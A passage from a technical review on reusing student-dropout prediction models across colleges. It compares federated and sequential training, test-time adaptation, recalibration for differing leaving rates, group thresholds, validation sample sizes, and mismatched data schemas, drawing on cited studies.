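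Li and Lyu (2023), in *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, derived upper limits on how far each method can be from the best joint model after R rounds. They assumed that the model visits all M institutions in a new random order in every round. For a problem like penalised logistic regression, which has a single best solution, the part of the limit that depends on differences between institutions is

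federated averaging: L ζ² / (μ² R²)

sequential training: L ζ² / (μ² M R²).

L and μ are the steepest and shallowest curvature of the training error. ζ² measures how much the institutions' corrections to the model differ. At the best joint weights, these corrections average to zero, but each institution's own correction would still move the model, and ζ² is the average squared size of those corrections. With ten institutions, the limit for sequential training is a tenth of the limit for federated averaging.

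A smaller limit on the worst-case error does not guarantee a better result. In Li and Lyu's own simulations, when two institutions had training errors of the same shape but different best values, as in the failed-courses example, the difference substantially harmed sequential training but not federated averaging. When the shapes also differed, sequential training was faster and more accurate. Their explanation is that sequential training updates the model more often but less accurately. When the institutions are so different that averaging is inaccurate too, the more frequent updates give sequential training the advantage.

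They found the same on images, using everyday pictures divided among 500 simulated devices, ten of which took part in each round. When each device held pictures of only one category, a ResNet-18 network with 20 training steps per visit reached 77% accuracy with sequential training and 45% with federated averaging. With two categories per device, the figures were 85% and 82%, and in some other settings federated averaging was level or slightly ahead. Longer visits again did harm past a point, with sequential accuracy rising from one to five steps and falling from five to ten.

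In *Sharp Bounds for Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, Li and Lyu (2024) added lower bounds that match the upper bounds for problems with a convex (bowl-shaped) training error. They concluded that sequential training outperforms parallel training, at least when the institutions' data differ by a relatively large amount.

A device with only one category of picture corresponds to a college where every student leaves or every student stays. No college is like that, so retention models are probably moderate cases, where the theory favours neither method. The 83 centres in the Parkinson's study are closer to the extreme case, which may be one reason cyclical training did well there. The comparison also measures training in rounds rather than time, which favours sequential training because its rounds take longer.

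A federated group can entirely remove the effect of the differences between colleges by having each college take only one training step per round, using all its records. The weighted average of the results is then the same as a step on the pooled data, so the group would get the pooled model. But it would need far more rounds, and every round reveals new information about the students.

### Sequential or federated: real institutions

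Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020) make the most direct comparison on real institutions in *Federated learning in medicine*. They used brain scans from ten institutions to train a model that outlines tumours, keeping each institution's patients together. They measured the overlap between the model's outlines and the experts' with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The last column shows how well the model worked at an institution left out of the training, which is the closest to a borrower's situation.

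| Training method | New scans from the ten institutions | Institution left out |
|---|---|---|
| One institution's records (average of ten) | 0.733 | – |
| The largest institution's records | 0.824 | – |
| Single pass, smallest institution first | 0.825 | 0.785 |
| Cyclical, "random local" choice of final model | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Cyclical, "best local" choice of final model | 0.853 | 0.831 |
| Federated averaging | 0.857 | 0.835 |
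| Pooled records | 0.862 | 0.840 |

The single pass ended at the largest institution, and the resulting model did no better on the ten institutions' scans than one trained at that institution alone. It had apparently lost what it learned at the other nine. Sheller and colleagues also found that a single pass biases the model heavily towards the last site.

Cyclical training was nearly as good as federated averaging, but only with the better of the two rules for picking the final model. The model's quality rose and fell as it moved between institutions, and neither sequential method has a built-in way to check it on every institution's data. A coordinator can do this more easily by sending each version to all the institutions and collecting their scores. In an earlier study with artificial divisions of the data, the same group found that forgetting could get worse as the number of institutions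 grew. On average, federated averaging needed 2.26 times as many epochs as pooling.

In more recent studies, federated averaging also came close to pooling on real records. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) covers three institutions' health records, and its models trained with federated averaging had AUCs 0.011 to 0.024 below the pooled ones. When the coordinator instead combined the weights with an adaptive method called FedAdam, the AUCs were 0.132 to 0.168 below. In *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), the federated model had a higher AUC than the pooled one with 5, 10, 25 and 33 sites, and a lower one with 3, 40 and 50. At clinics that had not taken part in the training, the advantage of federated models grew from 0.041 with three sites to 0.097 with fifty, but even the best AUCs there were only about 0.6.

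Performing nearly as well as a model trained on pooled data is useful only if the pooled model beats a local one. In the study of three institutions' health records, federated training brought no substantive improvement over training on all of an institution's own data, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of transferring between independent sites. *A Case-Study Comparison of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Student's Dropout* (2023) reports a similar result for three online education providers with between 15,000 and 224,000 students. Federated averaging had a significantly lower AUC than the local model at all three, by 0.018 to 0.036. Training at one provider and then at the target, in a single pass, gave AUCs about equal to those of local models. All three providers had plenty of students, so there was little to gain from sharing.

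Small institutions have more to gain, but an averaged model can perform poorly for them. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), federated averaging had an accuracy of 77.5% on the hospitals' combined test data, but between 50.6% and 55.4% at two of the smaller sites, which is close to guessing. Giving every hospital equal weight in the average did not solve the problem. The overall figure looked good because most of the test data came from the larger hospitals. A small college that joins a federated group should therefore ask for its own AUC as well as the group's.

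A single pass may work better than Sheller and colleagues' results suggest if the model is protected against forgetting. In *A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models that estimate a person's age from molecular measurements. The model visited each centre once, moving only between centres where one trusted the other with its model, so the group needed no coordinator. To prevent forgetting, the method uses generative replay, in which a second model produces artificial records resembling those of earlier centres, and the next centre mixes them with its own. The errors were lower than with local models and comparable to those with federated averaging, and performance was stable when the researchers changed the order of the visits.

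Replay adds a privacy risk, because a program that imitates the earlier centres' records must be sent with the model. This program may reproduce some real records too closely, especially those of unusual people, so it would need at least the same checks as the model. Elastic weight consolidation requires sending only one extra number per weight. Nobody has compared the two methods on retention data.

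For a handful of colleges with logistic regressions, federated averaging is the safest choice if one of them, or a state agency, can act as coordinator. Without a coordinator, the colleges can pass the model around repeatedly, training it for one epoch per visit and using a new random order for each cycle. Every college can then test the final candidate models on its own past students. If each college can take part only once, the model should be trained last at the college most like the target.

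## Adjusting a borrowed model at the institution that receives it

Joint training requires partners to keep taking part, but a college that has received a finished model from the university can adjust it alone. Its options depend on what it knows about its own students.

| What the college has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Student records without outcomes | Source-free adaptation; a rough estimate of its leaving rate |
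| Its leaving rate, overall or by group | Correct the probabilities; choose thresholds |
| Outcomes for a few hundred past students | Recalibrate the model |
| Outcomes for several thousand past students | Fine-tune the model, or distil it into a local one |

### Adapting to records without outcomes

A college in its first year has records of its students' grades and courses, but not yet of who will leave. Source-free adaptation uses these unlabelled records to adjust the model. Yao and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling, TENT and SHOT on the community colleges in their study. All three methods use the model's own predictions in place of the missing outcomes.

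In pseudo-labelling, the college runs the model on its students and selects the confident predictions. It labels a student with a 0.03 probability of leaving as a stayer and one with a 0.96 probability as a leaver. It then continues training the model on these students as if the labels were real, and repeats the process with the updated model.

TENT, which *Tent* (2020) introduced, makes the predictions more decisive. It measures indecision by entropy:

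H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

TENT takes a batch of students, computes the average entropy of the model's predictions for them, and changes the model slightly to lower that average. Entropy is 0.69 for a predicted probability of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.1 and 0.06 for 0.01. According to *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022), TENT changes only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values by their average and spread within a batch.

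SHOT splits the network in two. The early layers, or feature extractor, turn a student's record into a list of internal features, and the final layer, or classifier, turns those into a probability. The college then takes these steps:

1. It keeps the classifier fixed, since that layer contains what the university's model learned about how leavers and stayers look.
2. It computes a centre for the leavers and one for the stayers. Each centre is an average of all students' internal features, weighted by the probability of leaving or of staying.
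3. It labels each student by the nearer centre, a step that *Adaptive Retention & Correction* (2024) compares to k-means clustering.
4. It retrains the feature extractor to match those labels and to increase the mutual information between records and predictions, which is H(average p) − average of H(p).

The subtracted term favours decisive predictions, as in TENT. The other term is largest when the predictions are split evenly between leaving and staying, which stops the model from predicting the same outcome for everyone.

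### Why adaptation made retention models worse

Yao and colleagues found that many models had lower AUCs after adaptation. They show these results only in a chart. They also give no settings for the three methods, so better tuning might have helped, but there are good reasons to expect poor results.

Pseudo-labelling and entropy minimisation reinforce the model's mistakes. As *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) points out, both work by making the model more confident in its own predictions. If the university's model is wrong about strong students who transfer, adaptation makes it more confident in those wrong predictions.

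Different outcome rates make this worse. The university's model gave all five invented students at the college probabilities below 0.5, although two of them left, so lowering the entropy pushes every probability towards zero. The adaptation should have corrected for the university's 10% leaving rate, but it would move the model further from the college's 40%.

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes how the extreme form of this failure develops in image models. When the data shift, groups of cases that the model previously separated can merge. Entropy minimisation then treats the merged group as one class, and eventually the model predicts that class for every case. The proposed remedy balances the predicted classes during adaptation, but it requires a good estimate of how common each class is. That estimate may become less accurate when outcome rates shift unevenly,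 as they have at the college.

The methods also suit images better than student records. TENT's original tests included ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial damage such as blur. Its error rate there was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for renormalising the model alone. Blurring a photograph does not change its correct label, but the relationship between student records and retention may differ between colleges.

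In *AdapTable*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested adaptation on six tabular datasets that include natural shifts between source and target. They found that neural networks clustered images by label but not tabular records, where people with very similar records often have different outcomes. SHOT's centres would then be of little use for assigning labels. The next table shows balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in per cent, where guessing gives 50.

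| Prediction task | Neural network, unadjusted | With pseudo-labelling | With TENT | Logistic regression, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (HELOC) | 53.2 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 63.5 |
| Voting | 76.5 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 80.2 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.1 | 60.5 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 56.3 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 61.6 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Diabetes | 55.2 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 71.0 |

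Neither method improved on the unadjusted network in any task. Plain logistic regression did better than the network in five of the six tasks, so the choice of model mattered more than the adaptation. A college that borrows a logistic regression model could not use TENT in its usual form, because the model has no batch-normalisation layers.

Kim and colleagues' own method, AdapTable, does not change the model's weights. It estimates the target's outcome rate from the unlabelled records and shifts the predictions to match. With gradient-boosted trees, it raised balanced accuracy in five of the six tasks. The largest gain was in childhood lead exposure, from 50.0 to 62.8, where the unadjusted trees had evidently predicted the same answer for every child. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so these gains may come entirely from rescaling the probabilities, with no improvement in ranking.

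Newer models that are pretrained on many tables so that they can handle new ones have the same problem. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), all the models of this type did worse under distribution shift on three of these datasets (credit, voting and lead exposure), by 0.003 to 0.060.

### Correcting for a different outcome rate

If the college knows its leaving rate, it can correct the scale directly. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard formula, which banks use to adjust estimates of loan default. With a rate of s at the source and t at the target, a probability p becomes

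p′ = (t/s) p / [ (t/s) p + ((1 − t)/(1 − s)) (1 − p) ].

The formula is simpler in odds, which are p / (1 − p). The university's rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the college's 40% is odds of 2 to 3. The ratio of the college's odds to the university's is (2/3) / (1/9) = 6, so the college multiplies every student's odds by 6. Ben's probability of 0.20 is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.60. In a logistic regression, the college only has to add log 6, or 1.79, to b₀.

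The correction keeps students in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.83, but it changes who gets a call. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probabilities is the same as a threshold of 1/7, about 0.14, on the original ones. The college would flag Ana, Ben and Chloe, and would no longer miss both leavers.

The formula assumes label shift, which means that the college may have more leavers than the university, but leavers must have the same mix of records at both institutions, and so must stayers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine changes in outcome rates with changes in the mix of cases. If many of the college's leavers are strong students who transfer, the assumption fails and the corrected probabilities will be wrong for them.

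The college can partly check whether label shift holds without knowing any individual outcomes. If it holds and the university's model was well calibrated at the university, the corrected probabilities should average about 40%. Tasche adds a test for colleges that have individual outcomes. Under label shift the AUC is the same at both institutions, so a clear difference rules out label shift.

Knowing the rate does not determine a single correct adjustment, as Tasche emphasises. The table compares three adjustments for the five students.

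| Student | University's model | Odds × 6 | Odds × 3.9 | Probability × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (left) | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Chloe (left) | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Dev | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Ella | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Expected leavers | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Multiplying the odds by 6 follows the formula, but it predicts that 2.5 of the five students would leave, when two did. The multiplier 3.9 makes the predicted probabilities average exactly 40%, the share who left, so it was fitted to these outcomes rather than chosen in advance.

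Multiplying the probabilities themselves by 2.5 also gives the right average, but it can produce probabilities above 1, since 0.45 would become 1.13. At a threshold of 0.5, the formula flags three students and the other two adjustments flag only Ana. Five students are too few to choose between the adjustments, but the same ambiguity exists in a class of a thousand.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds the same number to every predicted log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted probability in a small pilot group equals the group's outcome rate. A college can do the same with its published retention rate and its current students' records.

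The formula also needs the source's rate, as it appears in the training data. Some developers copy the records of leavers until they make up half the data, because this helps some programs learn. The model's predictions then reflect a 50% rate, whatever the true rate was, and the college's multiplier would be 0.67 instead of 6.

A college that doesn't know its own rate can estimate it under the same condition. Suppose 60% of the university's leavers and 15.6% of its stayers failed a first-term course, and a third of the college's students did. The college's leaving rate t must then satisfy

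0.60t + 0.156(1 − t) = 0.333,

which gives 40%. But suppose the college grades more strictly, so that 25% of its stayers fail. Then 39% of its students fail overall, and the same equation gives a leaving rate of 53%.

With many features, a computer estimates the outcome rate at the receiving institution by repetition. It corrects every predicted probability using a guessed rate, takes the average as the next guess, and continues until the guess stops changing. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimated rate became less accurate as the model's calibration worsened, but it stayed far closer to the true rate than the uncorrected rate did.

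### Choosing a threshold from past outcomes

A college that only needs a list of students to call can keep the model's predicted probabilities and change only the threshold. Yao and colleagues used each college's historical outcome statistics to set new thresholds. These caught a notably larger share of the students who left than the default threshold did, while overall performance, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), did not change notably.

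The MCC combines all four possible results. If TP is the number of flagged leavers, FP flagged stayers, TN unflagged stayers and FN unflagged leavers, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect model has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and guessing has an MCC of 0. Lowering the threshold can catch more leavers and leave the MCC unchanged, but still give advisers more work. Suppose a college has 400 leavers and 600 stayers. A high threshold that flags 120 leavers and 60 stayers has an MCC of 0.25, and so does a lower one that flags 240 leavers and 205 stayers. The lower threshold finds twice as many leavers, but advisers have to make 445 calls instead of 180. Yao and colleagues do not report how many students each threshold flagged, and a college with two advisers would need that number first.

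### Separate thresholds for groups of students

Yao and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each group, based on that group's past outcomes. These thresholds caught about as many leavers as a single adjusted threshold. Unlike the single threshold, they also made errors more equal between men and women and between underrepresented minority students and others.

The difference in errors between two groups was measured by equalised odds, which is the average of the gap in the share of leavers caught and the gap in the share of stayers wrongly flagged. Suppose one threshold catches 60% of the women who leave and 40% of the men who leave, and wrongly flags 20% of the women who stay and 10% of the men who stay. The score is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. If a lower threshold for men catches 55% of male leavers and wrongly flags 18% of male stayers, the score falls to (0.05 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.035.

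The college must calculate leaving rates by group from its own past students, because the federal retention figures separate full-time from part-time students but not men from women. A rate of 40% calculated from 30 past students has a standard error of nine percentage points, so the threshold for a small group could be far off.

Supporters of separate thresholds for different groups argue that a single threshold is not neutral if the model works less well for some students. A group will get less help if the model often misses its students who go on to leave, and an adviser's call does little harm to a student who didn't need it. Opponents object that two students with the same probability of leaving should get the same treatment. They also worry that a flag can lower a teacher's expectations, so flagging more students from one group could harm that group.

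Much of the disagreement over separate thresholds depends on calibration within each group. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 for women and 0.3 for men, and the model gives a man and a woman the same 0.35 probability of leaving. Only the man gets a call. If men with that score leave 45% of the time, the lower threshold makes up for the model underestimating their risk. If both groups leave 35% of the time, the college is helping only one of two students at equal risk because of sex. Equalised odds does not distinguish these cases, so a college should compare predicted and observed rates in each group before it sets separate thresholds.

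American law limits what the college can do even when the model is wrong. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in education programmes. The Constitution's equal protection clause also binds public colleges. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. That case concerned competition for a fixed number of places. Students compete for advisers' calls in the same way only if advisers have time for a fixed number of students.

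In February 2025, the Department of Education told colleges that the ruling's reasoning extended to all of campus life, including administrative support. A federal judge in Maryland struck down that guidance in August 2025 on procedural grounds, so the decision did not settle whether race-specific thresholds are lawful. In hiring, however, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests.

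Race-specific thresholds are a serious legal risk for an American college, and sex-specific ones need a strong justification. Lowering the threshold for everybody avoids the problem if advisers can make the extra calls. The college could also investigate why the model underestimates a group's risk and add the missing factor, such as part-time work, to the model.

### Recalibrating with a few hundred outcomes

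With individual outcomes, the college can correct more than the overall level. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers:

log-odds of p′ = α + β × log-odds of p.

The number α moves all the probabilities up or down, and β stretches or compresses them. If α is 0 and β is 1, the model needs no correction. A β below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The ranking of the predictions stays the same as long as β is positive.

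In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) used this method in a network of three Tennessee hospitals, with a model that predicts unplanned readmission. They compared the number of records each hospital had with the number that statistical guidelines require for recalibration.

| Hospital | Records required | Records available |
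|---|---|---|
| Urban academic centre | about 14,200 | 42,303 |
| Larger rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Smaller rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

When the rural hospitals recalibrated with their own records, calibration moved closer to the ideal on average but varied more from year to year. Combining all three hospitals' records did not help the rural hospitals. The academic centre supplied 88% to 97% of the data, so the result was nearly the same as the centre's own calibration.

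The requirements are high partly because this model ranks patients poorly, with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.68. Its predictions probably fall in a narrow range, which makes β hard to estimate. A retention model with an AUC of 0.75 would need far fewer records.

Brown and colleagues also used intensive-care records to simulate hospital networks, training a model to predict death at a main site and recalibrating it at smaller ones. Without local recalibration, the model had an α of −0.87 and a β of 0.54 in one group of smaller north-eastern hospitals. With those values, only about 47% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% would die.

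Recalibration usually helped even when the guidelines were not met. The paper reports results in full for two regions and two designs, which give 12 comparisons at smaller sites. In 11 of them, α and β were closer to the ideal after recalibration on the available local records than with the main site's calibration. The exception was a group of small southern hospitals with 3,242 patients, where local recalibration increased the distance from the ideal from 0.20 to 0.77.

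The researchers tried to make up the shortage by copying existing records at random. Copies contain no new information, and in 12 of 13 simulated comparisons, copying them did no better than using the local records once. Synthetic records from a program trained on all the hospitals' data sometimes helped. At the small southern hospitals they reduced the distance from 0.77 to 0.39, but keeping the main site's calibration was still better. This method also assumes that the main hospital may see the others' records.

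With only 200 outcomes, the college should probably adjust α and leave β alone. Its estimated leaving rate would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to correct for a difference between rates of 10% and 40%. An estimate of β from so few students could easily be off by 0.3.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Recalibration cannot change the order of the students. If failed courses matter less at the college than at the university, the college has to change the weights. In fine-tuning, it starts from the borrowed weights θ* and continues training on its own outcomes, usually with a penalty for moving too far:

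minimise L_college(θ) + (λ/2) Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

This is elastic weight consolidation with the same importance for every weight, so the university doesn't have to send anything extra.

Suppose the borrowed weight on failed courses is 1.0, while the college's 300 records alone suggest 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. If weights typically differ between institutions by about 0.3, the two figures are equally reliable and the best estimate is 0.7. If 3,000 records also suggested 0.4, the standard error would be about 0.09 and the best estimate about 0.45. λ should therefore have less influence as the college's records accumulate. The results from the three online education providers are a poor guide for a college with 300 records, because each provider had at least 15,000 students.

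Fine-tuning requires the model's weights. If a vendor provides only predictions, the college can use distillation, which means training one model to match another's predicted probabilities. Nyemba, Yan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Distillation to Enhance the Portability of Risk Models Across Institutions*. They predicted hospital readmission within 30 days, using a national insurance database with about 1.1 million patients and Vanderbilt University Medical Center's data on 53,810. They trained a local model on local outcomes, ran the local patients through the other institution's model, and then trained the local model further to match those predictions.

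| Measure and test site | Local model | Borrowed model, unchanged | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, national database | 0.585 | 0.610 | 0.611 |
| AUC, Vanderbilt | 0.607 | 0.600 | 0.614 |
| Precision-recall area, national database | 0.290 | 0.260 | 0.295 |
| Precision-recall area, Vanderbilt | 0.300 | 0.259 | 0.308 |

The precision-recall area summarises what share of flagged patients return to hospital as the model finds more of the patients who do. The distilled model was slightly better than the others on every line, but every AUC was close to 0.6. Its gain in AUC over the local model was statistically significant across eight repeated splits of Vanderbilt's data.

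The last stage of training uses only the borrowed model's predictions and no local outcomes. If it ran long enough, the distilled model would become a copy of the borrowed one, so any benefit must come from stopping early. Averaging the two models' predictions might work just as well, but Nyemba and colleagues do not report that comparison. Distillation also needs a long history of local outcomes to train the local model, so a college that can do it already has a usable model and stands to gain about 0.01 in AUC.

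### Why reweighting requires shared records

The university could also reweight its student records to resemble the college's and retrain the model, as Ren and colleagues did with psychiatric patients. This requires individual feature records from the target institution, here the college, but not outcomes (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026, *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*).

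Either the college would have to send the university its students' grades, ages and courses, or the university would have to send the college its own records. Leaving out the outcomes wouldn't help, because FERPA protects the rest of the record too. El-Hay and Yanover's method avoids sending individual records by using only averages.

The benefits of reweighting also vary. In one sepsis study that Ploddi and colleagues review, it consistently improved the AUC but not calibration. In a simulation from another study, it helped considerably when the model's formula was wrong and very little when the formula was right. In education, Luzan and Brooks found that reweighting reduced the disparity between demographic groups in a simulation where the institution could support only 10% of its students.

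### How many local outcomes a check needs

The college needs real outcomes to find out whether the model works, whatever adjustment it makes. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 people with the outcome and ideally 200 or more. To reach 100 leavers, the college, where 40% leave, would need 250 students, while a university where 2% leave would need 5,000.

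Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the predictions vary. They calculate the required sample size separately for each measure. Their example is a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, with an AUC of 0.77 and an outcome rate of 43%, close to the college's situation. Estimating the AUC to within about 0.05 takes 347 people, 149 of them with the outcome. Estimating the calibration slope, the β of recalibration, to within 0.15 takes 949 people, 408 of them with the outcome.

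Researchers simulated repeated checks of a perfectly calibrated model to show the effect of sample size. The table shows how much the measured risk varied, in most of the range, for people with the same predicted risk.

| People in the check | People with the outcome | Spread of measured risk |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

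With 233 people, a perfect model could appear to be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Beyond 949, a lot of extra data brings little improvement. A college with 1,000 new students a year would reach that number with one intake, but a college with 300 would need more than three. Older intakes may no longer resemble current students.

The college should also test the model on students whose data it did not use to adjust it. The audit that matched average probabilities to a pilot group used three separate sets of labelled cases to correct the probabilities, choose thresholds and measure the results. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they chose among calibration methods for their models of antibiotic resistance at four medical centres by the error on the test set, then reported that same error. They therefore call for independent calibration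 before clinical use.

The most recent intake makes the best test set. When Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues split their data by date instead of at random, the AUC fell by about 0.04 on average. A college that tests on a random half of several years' students would not see that loss until it applied the model to the next year's intake.

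## When institutions record their data differently

The methods so far (voting, sequential training, recalibration and distillation) all depend on the college giving a borrowed model the same kinds of inputs that the university used to train it. A model file holds weights and a list of column names, and the formula accepts any numbers under those names. If the college enters the wrong kind of number, the model will usually still return a probability, without any warning.

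### Four kinds of mismatch

The examples in this table are invented.

| Problem | At the university | At the college |
|---|---|---|
| A variable is missing | Applicants submit their high school grades | The college admits everyone and does not ask for grades |
| The coding differs | The records give the percentage of units a student failed | The records give the number of units failed |
| The name is the same but the meaning differs | "Withdrawn" covers any course dropped after week two | "Withdrawn" covers only courses dropped after week ten |
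| The time or the reason differs | Only students in academic trouble meet an adviser in the first month | Every student meets an adviser in the first month |

A missing variable is the easiest problem to notice. The college can fill in a typical value or ask the university to retrain the model without the variable, but both options lose information. Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction across healthcare settings*, give the example of the Children's Hospital Early Warning Score, which only some children's hospitals calculate. A model that relies on the score cannot run at hospitals that don't calculate it, and a model built without it ignores useful information at those that do.

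A coding difference is easy to fix once somebody finds it. Suppose the university's model adds 0.04 to a student's z for every percentage point of units failed. For a student who failed 3 of 12 units, or 25%, it adds 1.0. If the rest of the model adds up to −2, z is −1 and the predicted probability of leaving is 0.27. If the college enters the number of units failed, 3, instead of the percentage, the model adds only 0.12 and the probability is 0.13.

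A difference in meaning is harder to find because the column headings match. At the university, a student who drops every course in week five is recorded as having withdrawn from 100% of units. The college's records would show no withdrawals for the same student, and possibly no courses.

Differences in time and reason are the hardest to fix, because both institutions may have recorded the facts correctly. In the table, the university's model learned that an early meeting with an adviser is a sign of trouble, so it would raise the predicted probability of leaving for every student at the college. Barak-Corren and colleagues found similar patterns in their earlier work on predicting which emergency patients a hospital will admit. At one hospital, an order for a calcium test was a strong predictor, because doctors ordered it as part of a routine set of tests for the sickest patients. At another,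 patients with a recorded height were more likely to be admitted, because staff measured height almost only in patients who needed chemotherapy or had a severe eating disorder.

Such traces of staff behaviour can account for much of a model's accuracy. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and care-team activity. Without laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes, they performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. The article warns against assuming that this advantage will hold at other hospitals.

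### A year spent on a common schema

The usual remedy is a common schema. Gardner and colleagues spent a year building one with their four universities. American institutions have similar reporting duties and use similar software, which helped, but the work still required people who knew the subject and people who knew each university's records.

The researchers dropped a variable if any university lacked enough data on it or if they could not reconcile its definitions. They kept related variables that they could convert to a shared form. This left 29 variables and the outcome. The paper doesn't name the dropped variables, but none of the 29 concerns financial aid. Concordia's records, which Fields and colleagues used, have 48 variables, including financial aid and participation in support programmes.

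Merging categories also loses detail. The federal subject classification gives biochemical engineering the code 14.43, but the common schema keeps only the 14, which covers all of engineering. Code 51 similarly combines nursing with dental hygiene and medical assisting. This matters little at a university with few such programmes, but at a community college they may be among the largest, and their students may leave at very different rates.

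The schema includes every sex and ethnicity category that any of the four universities used, but the records are still not comparable. University C's training data cover about 20,000 students, with none recorded as being of two or more races, compared with 4% to 5% at each of the other three. C presumably recorded such students under a single group or under none. A model trained at C would then have learned nothing about this category, and AUC gaps between ethnic groups at C and at A would be based on different definitions of those groups.

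Each university ran a shared program to check its converted records. The program requires every value to fall within a permitted range, so it would reject a grade average of 85 on a scale from 0 to 4. It would not catch the error in the failed-units example, because the range for that variable is 0 to 100, which includes 3.

Staff at both institutions could also check for differences without using real records, by inventing the same ten students, entering their courses and grades by hand, and running their usual export programs. Any column that differs between the two files is coded or defined differently. This would reveal the difference in withdrawals if one of the invented students dropped a course in week five, but it would not reveal why advisers meet students.

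A schema that suits one group of institutions may not suit another. Gardner and colleagues deleted records that lacked high school grades or scores on the ACT admission test, because very few students at their universities were missing them. At a college that doesn't ask for the ACT, the same rule would delete almost every student's record.

Adding institutions also tends to shorten the list of shared variables. If each institution lacked a random 5% of the candidate variables, four institutions would share 81% of them, but 27 would share only 25%. Real gaps overlap much more than in this example, since most colleges lack the same variables. Still, Yao and colleagues, who built a shared schema for 27 institutions, list as a limitation that relying on common features may exclude important indicators. They call for research on transferring models between institutions with different sets of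 variables.

Neither study measured how much accuracy was lost by limiting models to the schema's shared variables, because the local baseline models used only those variables too. A college that trained a model on everything it records might do better than these local models, and it would then lose more accuracy by borrowing a model than the studies report.

### Three emergency departments

Barak-Corren and colleagues come closer to measuring how much differences in recording hurt a model's predictions. They used a year of visits to three American emergency departments, 288,962 in all, to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. Boston Children's Hospital admitted 19.1% of its patients, Children's Hospital Los Angeles 7.9%, and South Shore Hospital, a general hospital in Massachusetts, 26.9%. All the models used gradient-boosted trees.

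They trained a model at each hospital and applied it unchanged at the others. They also tried a compromise they call calibration, in which the target hospital takes the list of variables that the source's model selected and trains a new model on its own patients using only those variables. This differs from the recalibration described earlier, which rescales the probabilities. The table gives the AUCs, with the source hospital in brackets.

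| Tested at | Local model | Borrowed model, unchanged | Borrowed list of variables, trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.90 | 0.62 (Los Angeles), 0.64 (South Shore) | 0.87 (Los Angeles), 0.88 (South Shore) |
| Los Angeles | 0.93 | 0.85 (Boston), 0.62 (South Shore) | 0.92 (Boston), 0.92 (South Shore) |
| South Shore | 0.93 | 0.74 (Boston), 0.65 (Los Angeles) | 0.91 (Boston), 0.91 (Los Angeles) |

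Using another hospital's list of variables lowered performance by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas using its finished model lowered it by 0.08 to 0.31. Most of the loss therefore came from differences between hospitals in what the variables predicted, rather than from the choice of variables. A model trained on all three hospitals' pooled records performed as well as the local models.

The worst transfer was from a children's hospital in Los Angeles to one in Boston. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the patients who went home. At that threshold, Boston's own model found 68% of the patients Boston admitted, while the Los Angeles model found 10%, no better than flagging patients at random.

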